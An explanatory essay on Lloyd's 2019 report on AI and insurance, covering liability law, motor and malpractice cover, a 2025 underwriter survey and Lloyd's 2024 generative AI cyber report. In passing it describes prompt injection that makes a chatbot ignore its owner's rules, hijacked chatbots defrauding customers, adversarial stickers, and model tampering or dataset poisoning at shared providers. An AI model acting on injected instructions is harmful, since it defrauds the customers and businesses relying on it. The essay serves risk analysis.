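# "Taking control: artificial intelligence and insurance": the 2019 report by Lloyd's of London

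## What the report is and how it describes artificial intelligence

*Taking control: artificial intelligence and insurance* is a 60-page report by Lloyd's of London and the University of Surrey on what artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for insurers. It appeared in spring 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Taking control* discusses the losses that AI could cause among the businesses that insurers cover, and how insurers could use AI themselves.

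### Lloyd's and the vocabulary of insurance

Lloyd's is a marketplace, not an insurance company. A business that wants cover usually goes to a broker, who takes the risk to specialist underwriters in the Lloyd's building in London. The underwriters decide whether to insure the risk, at what price and on what terms. They work for managing agents, companies that each run one or more syndicates. A syndicate is a group of investors, or "members", who put up capital and accept insurance risks together. According to Lloyd's *Understanding our marketplace*, a syndicate is not a legal entity and forms for a single calendar year, though in practice most continue from year to year. Lloyd's *How the market works* lists 52 managing agents, 77 syndicates and 384 registered brokers at the end of 2022. Lloyd's (2026) put the market's gross written premium for the first half of 2026 at £34.7 billion.

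The Corporation of Lloyd's runs and oversees the Lloyd's market but, according to Lloyd's, does not itself insure anyone. The 2019 report came from the Corporation, and no underwriter had to act on it because each syndicate sets its own appetite for risk. The report's acknowledgements include three staff from the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), the managing agents' separate trade body.

Insurers sort their business into lines, such as motor, cyber or product liability. Within a line, first-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as income a firm loses after criminals hijack its chatbot. Third-party cover pays what the policyholder owes to others, such as customers whom the criminals defraud through the chatbot. Professional indemnity covers claims that a firm's advice or service was negligent. Fidelity insurance covers a firm's losses from dishonesty by its employees. An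 exclusion is wording that removes a named peril from a policy's cover.

Insurance policies often don't mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for an AI loss that it never priced. The market now calls this silent AI exposure. Affirmative AI cover is wording that expressly insures specified losses caused by AI. "Taking control" uses neither term.

Accumulation means many insured losses arising from one cause at the same time. Earthquakes and hurricanes can cause it, and the *Lloyd's Manual* published by HMRC, the UK tax authority, has an entry on the reinsurance that insurers buy against it. Software creates the same problem, but the losses need not be confined to one region. In a presentation on cyber risk, Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) warned that one event can spread worldwide and hit thousands of businesses, leaving an insurer with heavy losses from all of them at once.

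### Authors, method and dates

Two of the six authors, Roger Maull and John Collomosse, were Surrey academics. Maull, a professor of management systems, had moved to the University of Exeter before the report was published. Collomosse was a professor of computer vision. Steve Brewer ran Infoculture, a small firm that supports organisations through digital change. Anna Bordon and Kristian Jones worked in Lloyd's innovation team. James Breeze of the insurer AXA XL contributed a box on property surveys.

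"Taking control" is based on a literature review, followed by "expert elicitations" with academics, technologists, economists and insurers. Those consulted included staff of Apollo, Beazley, Asta and AXA XL, and founders and staff of start-ups from the Lloyd's Lab, the market's programme for trying out new products. The report does not set out the questions they were asked or attribute any particular claim to an interviewee. Three of the start-ups, ZASTI, Geollect and Layr, also feature as case studies, and the only source given for each is the company's own website. The report gives insurers a list of things that might go wrong, but it does not model losses or put probabilities on its scenarios.

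Lloyd's published a companion report, *Taking control: robots and risk* (2019), at the same time. Maull and Brewer wrote it with Wendy Maull, an engineer and former research fellow at Exeter. It covers "cobots", machines that work alongside people and extend their physical abilities, but not software bots. It does quote interviewees by number, and one of them said that too few cobots were in use to produce accident statistics. AI poses the same difficulty, because underwriters price a risk largely from past claims and a new technology has none.

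Lloyd's probably published *Taking control* (2019), or at least the finished version, on 24 April 2019, although its web page for the report is dated 11 March. The press release, Lloyd's *Artificial intelligence and robots create new risks and opportunities* (2019), is dated 24 April and quotes Trevor Maynard, then head of innovation, on the publication of both reports "today". Business Insurance also reported the release that day in *With AI, insurers confronted with new risk landscape* (2019). The text of *Taking control* also refers to trials that Lloyd's ran between January and April 2019.

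Maynard said the report was meant to guide underwriters on best practice and give some insight into where AI and robotics were heading. The disclaimer at the front, however, states that the report "does not constitute advice of any kind".

### The picture of AI

Lloyd's offers no single definition of AI because it considers none suitable for every context. The report borrows a dictionary phrase, "the capability of a machine to imitate intelligent human behaviour", and uses AI as an umbrella term. The term includes machine learning, in which a computer improves at a task by working through data, and deep learning, which does this with large neural networks.

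"Taking control" emphasises the difference between automated and autonomous systems. An automated system follows instructions a programmer wrote in advance. An autonomous system has a programmed goal and acts "independently" to reach it. For example, the online grocer Ocado was developing a robotic arm to pack some 50,000 kinds of item. Its engineers gave the arm a vision system that finds a good place to grip whatever lies in the crate, rather than modelling each item. Nobody has decided in advance how the arm will pick up a particular bag of oranges, and if it crushes them, no line of code contains the mistake. The report presents the shift from automated to autonomous systems as the root of the new risks.

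The decisions are also hard to explain. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on the total. In training, developers show the network examples paired with the right answers, thousands of times over, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to those answers. The developers then fix the weights and put the network to use. Deep networks of 2018 could have more than 100 layers and tens of millions of weights. An engineer can look at every weight and still not know why the network rejected a particular loan or claim, which is what "Taking control" means by a "black box".

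It is much easier to measure how often a network is right. Developers hold back part of their data during training and test the network on it. The report's best example is a network that the AI company DeepMind trained on 14,884 three-dimensional eye scans to recommend whether a patient needed referral. Its recommendations were wrong for 5.5% of 997 patients whose scans were not used in training. The two best of eight specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% of the patients when they worked from the scans alone.

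A figure like 5.5% holds only for cases that resemble the test, though. "Taking control" says that nobody can assemble a test set of all the conditions a driverless car will meet, so at some point the developer has to make "a judgement call" about whether the system is ready for release. This is true of all software, as the report notes, but it matters more for a system whose behaviour in new situations nobody wrote down. It is a practical problem for underwriters because a test gives the failure rate in situations the developer foresaw, while many of the worst claims are likely to come from situations the developer did not foresee.

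The last distinction is between narrow and strong AI. Narrow AI solves one kind of problem in a bounded area, as a customer-service chatbot does. The report defines strong AI inconsistently, first as AI that can solve problems it has never seen before, then on the next page as AI "capable of reasoning beyond human capacity", and in the conclusion as AI that nobody could tell apart from human intelligence. These definitions set quite different thresholds, and the choice between them affects how one judges the report's forecasts.

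### Four areas of risk

The report's chapter on risk has four headings, and the evidence under them is uneven.

In its discussion of transparency and trust, "Taking control" warns that a black box may apply rules that its owner does not know about and that may even be illegal. It presents "explainable AI", research into methods that show why a network reached a result, as a possible remedy. It gives no example of a loss caused by an unexplained decision.

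The report's discussion of ethics, which is mostly about bias, is more concrete. It cites a recruitment tool that Amazon tested, which learned from ten years of job applications. Many of the applicants were men, and the tool taught itself to prefer male candidates, which made it unusable. The example is useful because it shows how a tool can learn bias from past records without anyone intending it.

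"Taking control" begins its discussion of liability with the ordinary rule that a manufacturer is responsible for defects in its product. The authors doubt that this rule fits AI, since a harmful decision may stem from how the machine interpreted its surroundings rather than from its design. They write that either some person or company must bear responsibility, or AI systems may need a legal identity of their own. The argument here is abstract, and the report discusses who would pay under which policy later.

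The section on security mixes AI with general computing, and several of its cases concern ordinary software. The NotPetya malware spread through a small Ukrainian supplier of accounting software and disrupted firms as large as Maersk. The Heartbleed flaw was an accidental error in OpenSSL, which is open-source software, and went undetected until a researcher noticed its effects. "Taking control" cites it against the argument that open code is safe because so many people examine it. The example specific to AI is the "adversarial sticker", a printed pattern that makes an image-recognition system misread or miss an object that a person sees plainly. The report notes that few researchers had studied the security of AI systems themselves, and it predicts that criminals will use AI in their attacks.

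Lloyd's lists the risks differently elsewhere. The executive summary has a fifth heading, "uncertainty", for the general newness of the technology. The web page and press release list trust and transparency, ethics, security and "safety", which takes the place of the chapter's "liability". The chapter covers who pays when a machine hurts someone, but has no section on how safe the machines are. The press release also mentions the open question of who is liable, which suggests loose drafting more than a change of mind.

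### The forecasts and how they fared

Lloyd's divided the future of AI into three periods without giving years for them. It expected wider use of AI for constrained speech and vision tasks, recommendations and modelling behaviour in the short term. It expected self-driving vehicles and customer service in the medium term, and strong AI in the longer term.

Some predictions elsewhere in the report do have dates. The report called it unlikely that fully autonomous vehicles would be on the market before 2021. That was about right, since Waymo opened driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but only within a limited area. The report also repeated an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous, which cannot be checked yet.

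The most important dated forecast concerns training without human labels. Most of the systems described in the report learned from examples that people had annotated, and annotation is slow and expensive. "Taking control" presented this dependence as the main reason AI was confined to narrow tasks. It predicted that research on "unsupervised" training, which needs a great deal of data but no annotation, would yield advances within five years, by spring 2024.

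Large language models confirmed this. They learn by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, and nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, both well within the five years.

The forecast deserves credit, with some reservations. It was cautious, since the report described the field as already very active. Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, two language models that learned from unlabelled text, were public before the report came out, but it mentions neither. Human supervision did not disappear either, as developers still use people's written examples and ratings to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. The report suggested a modest use for the approach, detecting unusual behaviour that might signal a higher risk in underwriting. It did not predict that the same approach would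 produce a general-purpose writer and programmer. According to the report, an AI would perform better in a narrower domain, because its training data would cover more of what it was going to meet. Developers instead trained language models on the broadest data they could find, and on many language tasks the result beat systems built for that task alone.

The report also forecast that within five years deep Q-learning would move from video games, where researchers had used it, into real-world settings such as robotics and logistics. In deep Q-learning, a system learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. Learning by trial and error did reach mass use, but mainly as a way to tune language models after their initial training, and deep Q-learning had little part in that.

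The report seems to contradict itself on strong AI. The opening chapter places it "firmly within the realms of science fiction" and reports divided opinion on whether anyone could build it, but the conclusion predicts that in the longer term "we will see a shift to strong AI". The conflict is partly resolved by a close reading, because the first statement describes 2019 and refers to reasoning beyond human capacity, while the second is about the future and refers to intelligence at the human level. The report still moves from uncertainty about whether strong AI is possible to a prediction that it will arrive, and nothing in the pages between supports that change.

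How well the forecast has held up depends on which of the three thresholds is used. If strong AI means solving problems that a system has never seen before, the leading language models of 2026 qualify. If it means being indistinguishable from human intelligence, they fit badly, because they outperform most people at some tasks and still struggle with others that people find easy. "Science fiction" no longer describes the subject under any of the three. The report placed strong AI in the longer term without giving a date, so its forecast cannot be called early or late, but an insurer reading it in 2019 had no reason to think that strong AI might arrive within the next few policy renewals.

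## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

A liability policy pays only if its policyholder is legally liable for the harm. Which insurer bears an AI loss therefore depends on who is legally liable for what the system did. The system itself cannot be liable, as Lloyd's accepted in 2019, although its report also raised the idea of giving AI a legal identity. In 2017 the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons", but the Commission left the proposal out of its 2018 strategy.

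English law seems unlikely to take up the idea either. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The taskforce concluded that an AI has no legal personality and that ordinary contract and negligence law will settle most claims. The statement does not bind the courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). The experts the drafters consulted included Ryan Abbott, who had also advised on the 2019 report.

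### Product liability and recall

Lloyd's began its review of insurance lines with products. A machine that relies on AI may stop, break down or do something dangerous in a situation that nobody tested. It may also fail because of a communication error with another machine or with the infrastructure around it. If someone is hurt, a court might divide the fault among the company that made or sold the product, the company that supplied the AI and the business that used it. Each would then claim on its own liability insurance. Recall insurance instead mainly pays the policyholder's own costs of tracing, withdrawing and repairing products. Those costs can arise before anyone has sued.

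The report's main example is a recall of driverless cars. After a series of accidents raises doubts about the cars' AI, manufacturers in several countries have to recall their vehicles, and long court cases follow over the system's design. A recall usually starts with one company's faulty part, but here the carmakers might all have bought the same software. They would then claim on their recall policies at about the same time and pursue the same supplier, whose own liability cover has a limit.

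Lloyd's predicted that companies would try to control this risk with warranties, indemnities and limits on liability in their contracts. EU law now restricts how far they can do this. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. Like the old rules, it imposes strict liability, which means that an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The main change for AI is that software now expressly counts as a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, so courts probably won't decide many cases under the new ones for some time.

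According to EUbusiness, the directive also eases the burden of proof for victims who face excessive difficulty because a case is scientifically or technically complex, as a case about a neural network may well be. Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that companies cannot exclude or limit their liability by contract. That rule protects the injured person, but a carmaker and its software supplier can still agree who finally bears the cost, so the indemnities that Lloyd's foresaw keep some of their use. The directive does not bind the UK, but a Lloyd's syndicate is exposed to it whenever a policyholder sells into the EU.

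The directive does much less for someone harmed by a business's careless use of a system that has no defect. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for such claims in 2022. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault caused the damage, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. It approved the withdrawal that July, and the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) made it official on 6 October. These claims therefore still depend on each country's law of fault, and an insurer that covers one firm across Europe has to deal with all of those laws.

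### Motor

A conventional third-party motor policy pays when the driver is at fault. A self-driving car may have no driver at fault, so the victim might have to sue the manufacturer instead. Lloyd's expected this to shrink the market for third-party motor cover in some territories and to increase manufacturers' demand for product liability insurance.

The UK had already decided that the motor insurer should pay first. Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the resulting injury and for most damage to other people's property. A cyclist hit by such a car can claim from its insurer without proving that anyone was careless. The person in the driving seat can also claim for their own injuries, which a conventional third-party policy would not cover. Once the parties have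 settled the amount, section 5 lets the insurer recover from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

The insurer's defences are narrow. It may refuse to compensate an insured person who made software changes that the policy prohibits, or who failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety. It still has to pay the cyclist in those cases, though it may recover the money from the person responsible. It also owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened wholly because they negligently let the car drive itself when this was inappropriate.

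The insurer may find it difficult to recover its money from the manufacturer. Section 5 puts the manufacturer "under the same liability" to the insurer as it had to the cyclist, so the insurer has to prove the defect or negligence that the cyclist did not have to prove. If it cannot, the motor insurer bears the loss. How much of the cost moves from motor to product liability therefore depends on how often insurers win these claims, which Lloyd's did not discuss.

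The report's account of the Act also has some mistakes. It describes the rule as applying to vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, but the Act relied on a list kept by the Secretary of State and does not mention levels. The report also says the Act defines the occupants of a self-driving car as "passengers", but the part on liability contains no such definition. The rule was also not yet in force when the report was published. The legal scholar James Goudkamp says it took effect on 21 April 2021, two years later.

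The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the system of regulation that the Act added. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a named organisation responsible for the way the vehicle drives. A person who has handed over control becomes a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but must stay awake, remain in the driving seat and make sure the car is insured. A vehicle that does not need a user-in-charge must have a licensed operator. The 2024 Act replaces the Secretary of State's list with authorisation and keeps the rule that the motor insurer pays. A public register of the responsible entities should at least help the insurer identify whom to pursue.

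Much of this is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) reported in July that the statement was still a draft, open for consultation until 9 September. The rules on permits for driverless passenger services came into force on 15 May, but London's first robotaxi service did not use them, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Its cars, which Wayve runs through Uber, hold private hire licences and so need a human driver by law. That affects who pays for an accident, because a car is "driving itself" under the 2018 Act only if nobody needs to monitor it. If the driver has to watch the road, the ordinary rules of fault probably apply.

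### Professional indemnity

Lloyd's discussed professional indemnity in a box about "robo-advisers", programs that use an algorithm to generate advice. An investment robo-adviser asks the customer a few questions and then assembles a portfolio of funds. If the advice is bad, the customer loses money but suffers no injury, and the software may have worked as intended. Product liability insurance is therefore poorly suited to the claim, which falls to the firm's professional indemnity policy. In 2019, Lloyd's considered the exposure limited because robo-advisers provided little guidance on how much to invest or how much risk to take.

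The box also discusses Woebot, a chatbot that offered cognitive behavioural therapy. A provider that keeps records of users' conversations risks a very damaging data breach. If it deletes them, it may have no evidence if someone makes a claim years later. Lloyd's did not say whether the provider or the designer of a chatbot would be liable for its advice, and recommended that the two settle this by contract.

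Lloyd's expected the most complicated cases to arise in a transition phase, when professionals use AI but still make the decisions. If an accountant relies on a faulty AI analysis and gives a client the wrong tax advice, the accountant is at fault because they should have checked the analysis, and their professional indemnity policy covers the claim. If the system advises the client directly and nobody reviews the advice, a negligent professional is much harder to identify.

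The taskforce's statement shows why this gap matters in English law. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya explains that this rule, called vicarious liability, does not extend to AI because it requires another legal person who is liable in the first place. In its recent survey, the Lloyd's Market Association suggested that, for professional indemnity, relying on AI may be like relying on junior staff, though possibly on a different scale. The comparison is a reasonable guide to how mistakes happen but a less reliable guide to liability. A client harmed by a junior's negligence can hold the firm responsible for it, whereas a client harmed by an AI error has to show that the firm was careless in choosing, using or checking the system, or that it broke a promise in the contract.

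People will disagree about how much checking is enough. The LMA pointed out that a firm cannot get the full benefit of AI if people must constantly oversee the output, so firms face commercial pressure to check less. But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), the taskforce found that professionals may also be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have done so. It also found that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. An indemnity insurer that has paid a claim may therefore have nobody to recover the money from.

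### Medical malpractice

A diagnostic system can harm patients by missing a disease or by detecting one that is not there. Lloyd's noted that even a tool that only helps with referrals could lead to liability if it sends patients for unnecessary or invasive procedures. It also expected defence costs to be high. With few precedents, the two sides would find it harder to settle out of court, and a trial might need experts in both AI and medicine.

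The report again distinguishes between AI as an aid and AI as the decision-maker. Lloyd's thought a malpractice insurer could easily exclude liability from the policy where it clearly lay with the AI. If a clinician used the AI as an aid, or someone set it up incorrectly, it would be harder to establish what had caused the harm and who was liable. The idea that liability could lie with the AI is hard to reconcile with the report's own statement that a machine cannot be liable. Some person or institution has to be liable, and for harm in a hospital, that is likely to be the hospital.

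The taskforce took the same view. A hospital has a "non-delegable" duty to treat its patients safely, so it remains responsible even when it entrusts the work to others. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, and it may be liable even if it was not negligent. A private hospital whose malpractice policy excluded decisions made by AI could therefore owe compensation with no insurance to cover it.

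The hospital can then try to recover its money. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) identifies two routes: an indemnity in the hospital's purchase contract for the tool, and a claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The claim works only if the developer was also liable to the patient. The patient still has to prove that the error caused the harm, which is often difficult if they were already ill.

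### An illustration: 200 clinics and one model

Lloyd's gave only one sentence to the risk that a badly designed algorithm could make a systematic error and lead many people to sue, though this may be the greatest difficulty for a malpractice insurer. In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 200 clinics, each with a 1% chance of a £1m claim in a given year because of a misread scan. The expected loss is 200 × 0.01 × £1m, or £2m, so the insurer needs £10,000 from each clinic to break even before expenses.

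If the clinics use different systems and their errors are independent, the number of claims has a variance of 200 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 claims, or £1.4m. The insurer would pay £6m or less in more than 99 years out of 100.

Now suppose that every clinic uses the same model, and that in any year it causes a claim either at all of them or at none. The insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying £200m. The expected loss is still £2m, but the standard deviation is £200m × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about £19.9m, which is 14 times as high.

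Real cases would fall between the two, because the clinics use the same model on different patients and some doctors will notice its mistakes. But even a weak correlation makes a large difference. If the correlation between any two clinics is 0.1, the standard deviation is about £6.4m.

An underwriter who assesses the clinics one at a time would see no difference, since each has the same 1% chance of the same claim. Past claims would not help much either, because with a fully shared model the chance of ten years without a claim is about 90%, and the insurer might lower its prices in response to that record.

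### What underwriters thought in 2025

Lloyd's did not rank the lines of insurance in its 2019 report. It put product liability and recall first and gave professional indemnity a single box. The executive summary names professional indemnity as an affected line but gives it no entry of its own. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) has since surveyed underwriters and released the results on 22 January 2026 with a press notice, *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026).

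In April 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association gave its members 65 loss scenarios across ten classes of business and invited them to answer 31 questions about any that they knew well. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers collect little information on how their customers use AI and have few claims to draw on. Only four scenarios received the minimum of six responses needed for analysis.

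The LMA gave each of the four scenarios a score out of 25 by multiplying two ratings out of five. "Viability" reflects whether respondents thought businesses were already using AI in the way described, how widely, and whether it was making real decisions. "Magnitude" reflects how much of a typical policy limit they thought one loss would use up. The table shows the results. The LMA did not publish the number of answers for each scenario, but its percentages imply the numbers given here.

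| Scenario | Answers | Viability | Magnitude | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity: wrong advice or service causes a client a loss | 19 | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| Cyber: an AI malfunction stops a firm's systems and interrupts its business | 8 | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Accident and health: a self-driving car injures a passenger | 11 | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Product recall: AI designs or makes a defective product | 6 | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

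The LMA labels the first two scores "moderate", the third "low" and the last "minimal". Elsewhere, its text gives professional indemnity a score of 10.37, apparently based on an earlier viability rating of 2.73, which would still be the highest. Professional indemnity came first mainly because of the size of the possible losses. About 58% of those who answered thought a loss could reach the full policy limit, although 89% considered their customers' risk management adequate.

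These scores reflect respondents' opinions rather than claims data. The LMA told respondents to assume that the policy covered the loss, so the results don't show how often an insurer would have to pay. With six or eight answers, one person could change a score noticeably, and the gap between professional indemnity and cyber is too small to support a firm conclusion.

The scores also don't show that Lloyd's was wrong to begin with products. The recall scenario concerns products, such as contaminated food, that AI designed or manufactured, and respondents rated it unlikely because they thought few firms used AI in that way. The recall that Lloyd's described in 2019 involved AI inside the product. The self-driving scenario is also narrow, since it concerns only the injured passenger's own accident policy, and that insurer may be able to recover the money from the motor insurer.

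The method is also limited because it measures the magnitude of one loss at a time, so the clinics with independent errors would receive the same score as the clinics with a shared model. The Lloyd's Market Association included a "systemic failure of automated vehicles" and four medical malpractice cases in its full list of scenarios, but none of them appears among the published scores. The association removed two scenarios about the aggregation of losses from the list.

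## Cyber attack, fraud and political risk in 2019 and in Lloyd's 2024 report

Some AI losses come from deliberate misuse rather than a mistake by the system. In 2019 Lloyd's also considered people who use AI to steal, deceive or cause unrest, and it discussed the resulting claims under cyber, fidelity and political risk insurance. It returned to cyber risk in March 2024 with a separate report on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or code.

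### Phishing and the insured event

A phishing message tricks its recipient into giving a criminal money, a password or access to a computer. Criminals used to choose between sending one crude template to a million people and spending hours on a convincing message to one person. Lloyd's expected chatbots to weaken that trade-off. A bot could personalise messages with data from earlier breaches, send them in bulk and reply to anyone who answered. It could also learn which messages worked best, though Lloyd's pointed out that these might not be the most human-sounding, since a fraudster mainly needs to reach the people who are easiest to deceive.

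Lloyd's advised insurers not to wait for a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell from conversation whether the other party is human, because a bot with some human-like traits would be enough for fraud. Criminals could steal a bot or use open-source software instead of building their own, and people could handle the parts of the fraud that the bot did badly. The advice was sound, and an underwriter who followed it would have started reviewing cyber policies well before ChatGPT was released.

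A successful phishing message may not count as an attack under a cyber policy. Suppose a message persuades a clerk to send £400,000 to a criminal's account. Nobody has broken into the firm's network, and the clerk had authority to make payments. A policy that pays only for unauthorised access to computers might not cover the loss. Lloyd's asked whether AI-driven phishing was intrusive enough to qualify as a "compromising attack", and said insurers would have to define the "insuring event" carefully.

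The definition also determines how many events have occurred, a question Lloyd's did not discuss. Suppose criminals take over a shop's chatbot and defraud 500 customers of £2,000 each. The shop is liable for the full £1m, and its policy has an excess of £10,000 per event, which it must bear itself. The insurer pays £990,000 if the whole campaign is one event, but nothing if each fraud is a separate event, because no single loss exceeds the excess. A bot can hold hundreds of different conversations in one campaign, so such disputes could become more common.

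### The policyholder's own bot

Lloyd's thought that if criminals hijacked a business's chatbot, the first-party claim for lost income might be more straightforward than the third-party claim for customers' losses. If the policy covers the hijacking, the insurer has to calculate the lost income, but nobody has to establish who was at fault.

The third-party claim usually depends on fault. The report's chapter on insurance says the business might be liable if it negligently failed to protect the bot, but the executive summary says the business could be liable if it "could not show" that it had taken reasonable security measures. The summary's wording puts the burden of proof on the business, whereas in an English negligence case the customer normally has to prove that the business was careless.

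Language models have since added a harder case, prompt injection, in which a member of the public can sometimes type instructions that lead a chatbot to ignore its owner's rules. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password or change any code, and the business itself invites the public to type into the chatbot. A policy written to cover unauthorised access may therefore not clearly cover such an attack.

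### Fidelity insurance and deepfakes

Lloyd's warned fidelity insurers that the risk of fraud might shift from staff who control a firm's money to staff who can access its computer systems. A systems administrator, for example, cannot approve a payment but may be able to read the finance director's emails and send the accounts team an instruction written by a chatbot in the director's style. An insurer that asks a firm only who can authorise payments would overlook the administrator.

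Lloyd's also discussed deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video made with AI) under fidelity insurance. It expected criminals to use them for identity fraud and to combine them with chatbots to win victims' trust. Fidelity is an odd place for this threat, because fidelity insurance covers dishonesty by employees, and an employee deceived by a deepfake is usually honest. In early 2024 a worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25m after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. A policy that covered only dishonesty by employees would not pay for a fraud like that, so a firm would need cover for deception by outsiders.

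In one of the report's examples, security researchers showed that malware could use deep learning to add or remove tumours in three-dimensional hospital scans. Lloyd's noted that criminals could use this to cause a misdiagnosis, sabotage research or support a fraudulent medical insurance claim. Although this was only a demonstration, a real attack could produce claims in several lines of insurance. The hospital might claim on its cyber policy for the intrusion and on its malpractice policy if a patient sued, and each insurer might argue that the other should pay.

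### Political risk

Political risk insurance protects businesses against events such as war, civil disturbance or a government's seizure of their property. Lloyd's thought AI could make such events more likely in two ways.

Lloyd's discussion of disinformation drew on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, which warned that AI could analyse people's moods and beliefs from available data. Propagandists could then target their messages more precisely, spread them more cheaply and support them with deepfakes.

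The other was unemployment. Lloyd's cited a 2018 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which found that automation was likely to significantly affect close to half of all jobs in its member countries. The effects would vary greatly by region, and Lloyd's expected many local economies to suffer more than Detroit did when its car industry declined. It suggested that the disruption might lead to protests, which might in turn lead to government interference and interrupted business. It expected this in developed countries as well as developing ones.

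The political risk argument is the most speculative part of the 2019 report's discussion of insurance lines. It requires automation to cause job losses, the job losses to cause unrest, and the unrest to damage an insured business, but Lloyd's gave no estimate for any of these steps. The argument also has less effect on policy wording than the one about phishing. If rioters burn down a warehouse, a policy that covers riots normally pays whether the riot was about automation or food prices. AI would change how often the insurer pays, and therefore what it should charge.

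Lloyd's recognised that changes in the frequency and severity of threats are critical for setting prices and capital, but in 2019 it left underwriters and actuaries to assess those changes.

### The four drivers in the 2024 report

Lloyd's *Generative AI* (2024) attempts part of that assessment for cyber risk. It begins with why such capable models had contributed so little to cybercrime, which Lloyd's attributed to three barriers. Developers kept their models' weights secret, large models were too expensive for most criminals to run, and companies trained their models to refuse harmful requests and monitored how people used them.

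Lloyd's believed these barriers began to fail in 2023. The weights of Meta's Llama model leaked early that year, and in July Meta released the more powerful Llama 2 openly. Other developers soon published versions without the safety training. By September, according to Lloyd's, a MacBook could run a model about as capable as GPT-3.5 without an internet connection, so nobody could monitor what the user did with it.

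The report then rates four drivers of cyber risk by the strength of the evidence and the potential impact of generative AI.

| Driver | Effect of generative AI | Evidence | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | Attackers find more flaws in software at lower cost | High | Very high |
| Campaign planning and execution | Attackers choose targets and write convincing messages more cheaply | High | High |
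| Risk and reward | Attackers conceal their identity and move stolen money more safely | Low | Low/medium |
| Single points of failure | Many businesses depend on the same few AI providers | Low in the summary table, medium in the detailed entry | Medium/high in the summary table, very high in the detailed entry |

Vulnerability discovery has the highest combined rating. Most attacks need several flaws in a row, because the attacker has to get into a system, move through it and then do damage. Having more flaws to choose from makes every step easier. Lloyd's thought that models could scan open-source code and reduce the cost of finding each flaw "by orders of magnitude", and could also search places that human experts find difficult, such as device drivers and the low-level software inside machines. Flaws in industrial control software might let an attacker cause physical damage.

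Defenders can run the same searches, but Lloyd's expected attackers to benefit more. A criminal group can spend months on one obscure product, while a company's security team must justify its budget and has little incentive to prepare for unlikely attacks. Old software may also be difficult or impossible to patch, even if a defender finds the flaw first.

The 2024 report's discussion of campaign planning expands on the 2019 account of phishing. It adds that a model could search large amounts of data for promising victims, translate messages into other languages and converse with victims in real time. The report also says that criminals had already broken into several companies by impersonating executives on video. In 2019 Lloyd's had described most of this as a possibility.

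Lloyd's was much less sure about risk and reward. Criminals weigh what they might gain against the chance of getting caught. A model might help them remove identifying features from malware or plant false ones that point to another group. But Lloyd's found it unclear how much models would help with this or with laundering the proceeds, so the low rating seems fair.

### Single points of failure

The conflicting ratings for single points of failure matter because this driver bears most directly on accumulation. Lloyd's rates the evidence low and the impact medium to high in the summary table, but medium and very high in the detailed entry three pages later. The executive summary gives no ratings that would settle the matter. The detailed entry is probably the better guide because it gives reasons, including that a small number of companies already supplied most of the services. Lloyd's may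 also have revised one version and forgotten to update the other.

Neither version defines "very high" as an amount of money or a probability. Lloyd's also used "impact" to mean both the number of losses and their size. An underwriter could use the ratings to decide which driver to study first, but could not calculate a price from them.

The report describes several ways a shared model could cause many losses. An outage at one provider could interrupt thousands of businesses. An attacker who broke into the provider could steal data customers had submitted, or alter the model so that it gave biased answers without anyone noticing. Someone could plant harmful examples in a dataset that several developers use for training. Coding assistants could write the same flaw into many companies' software.

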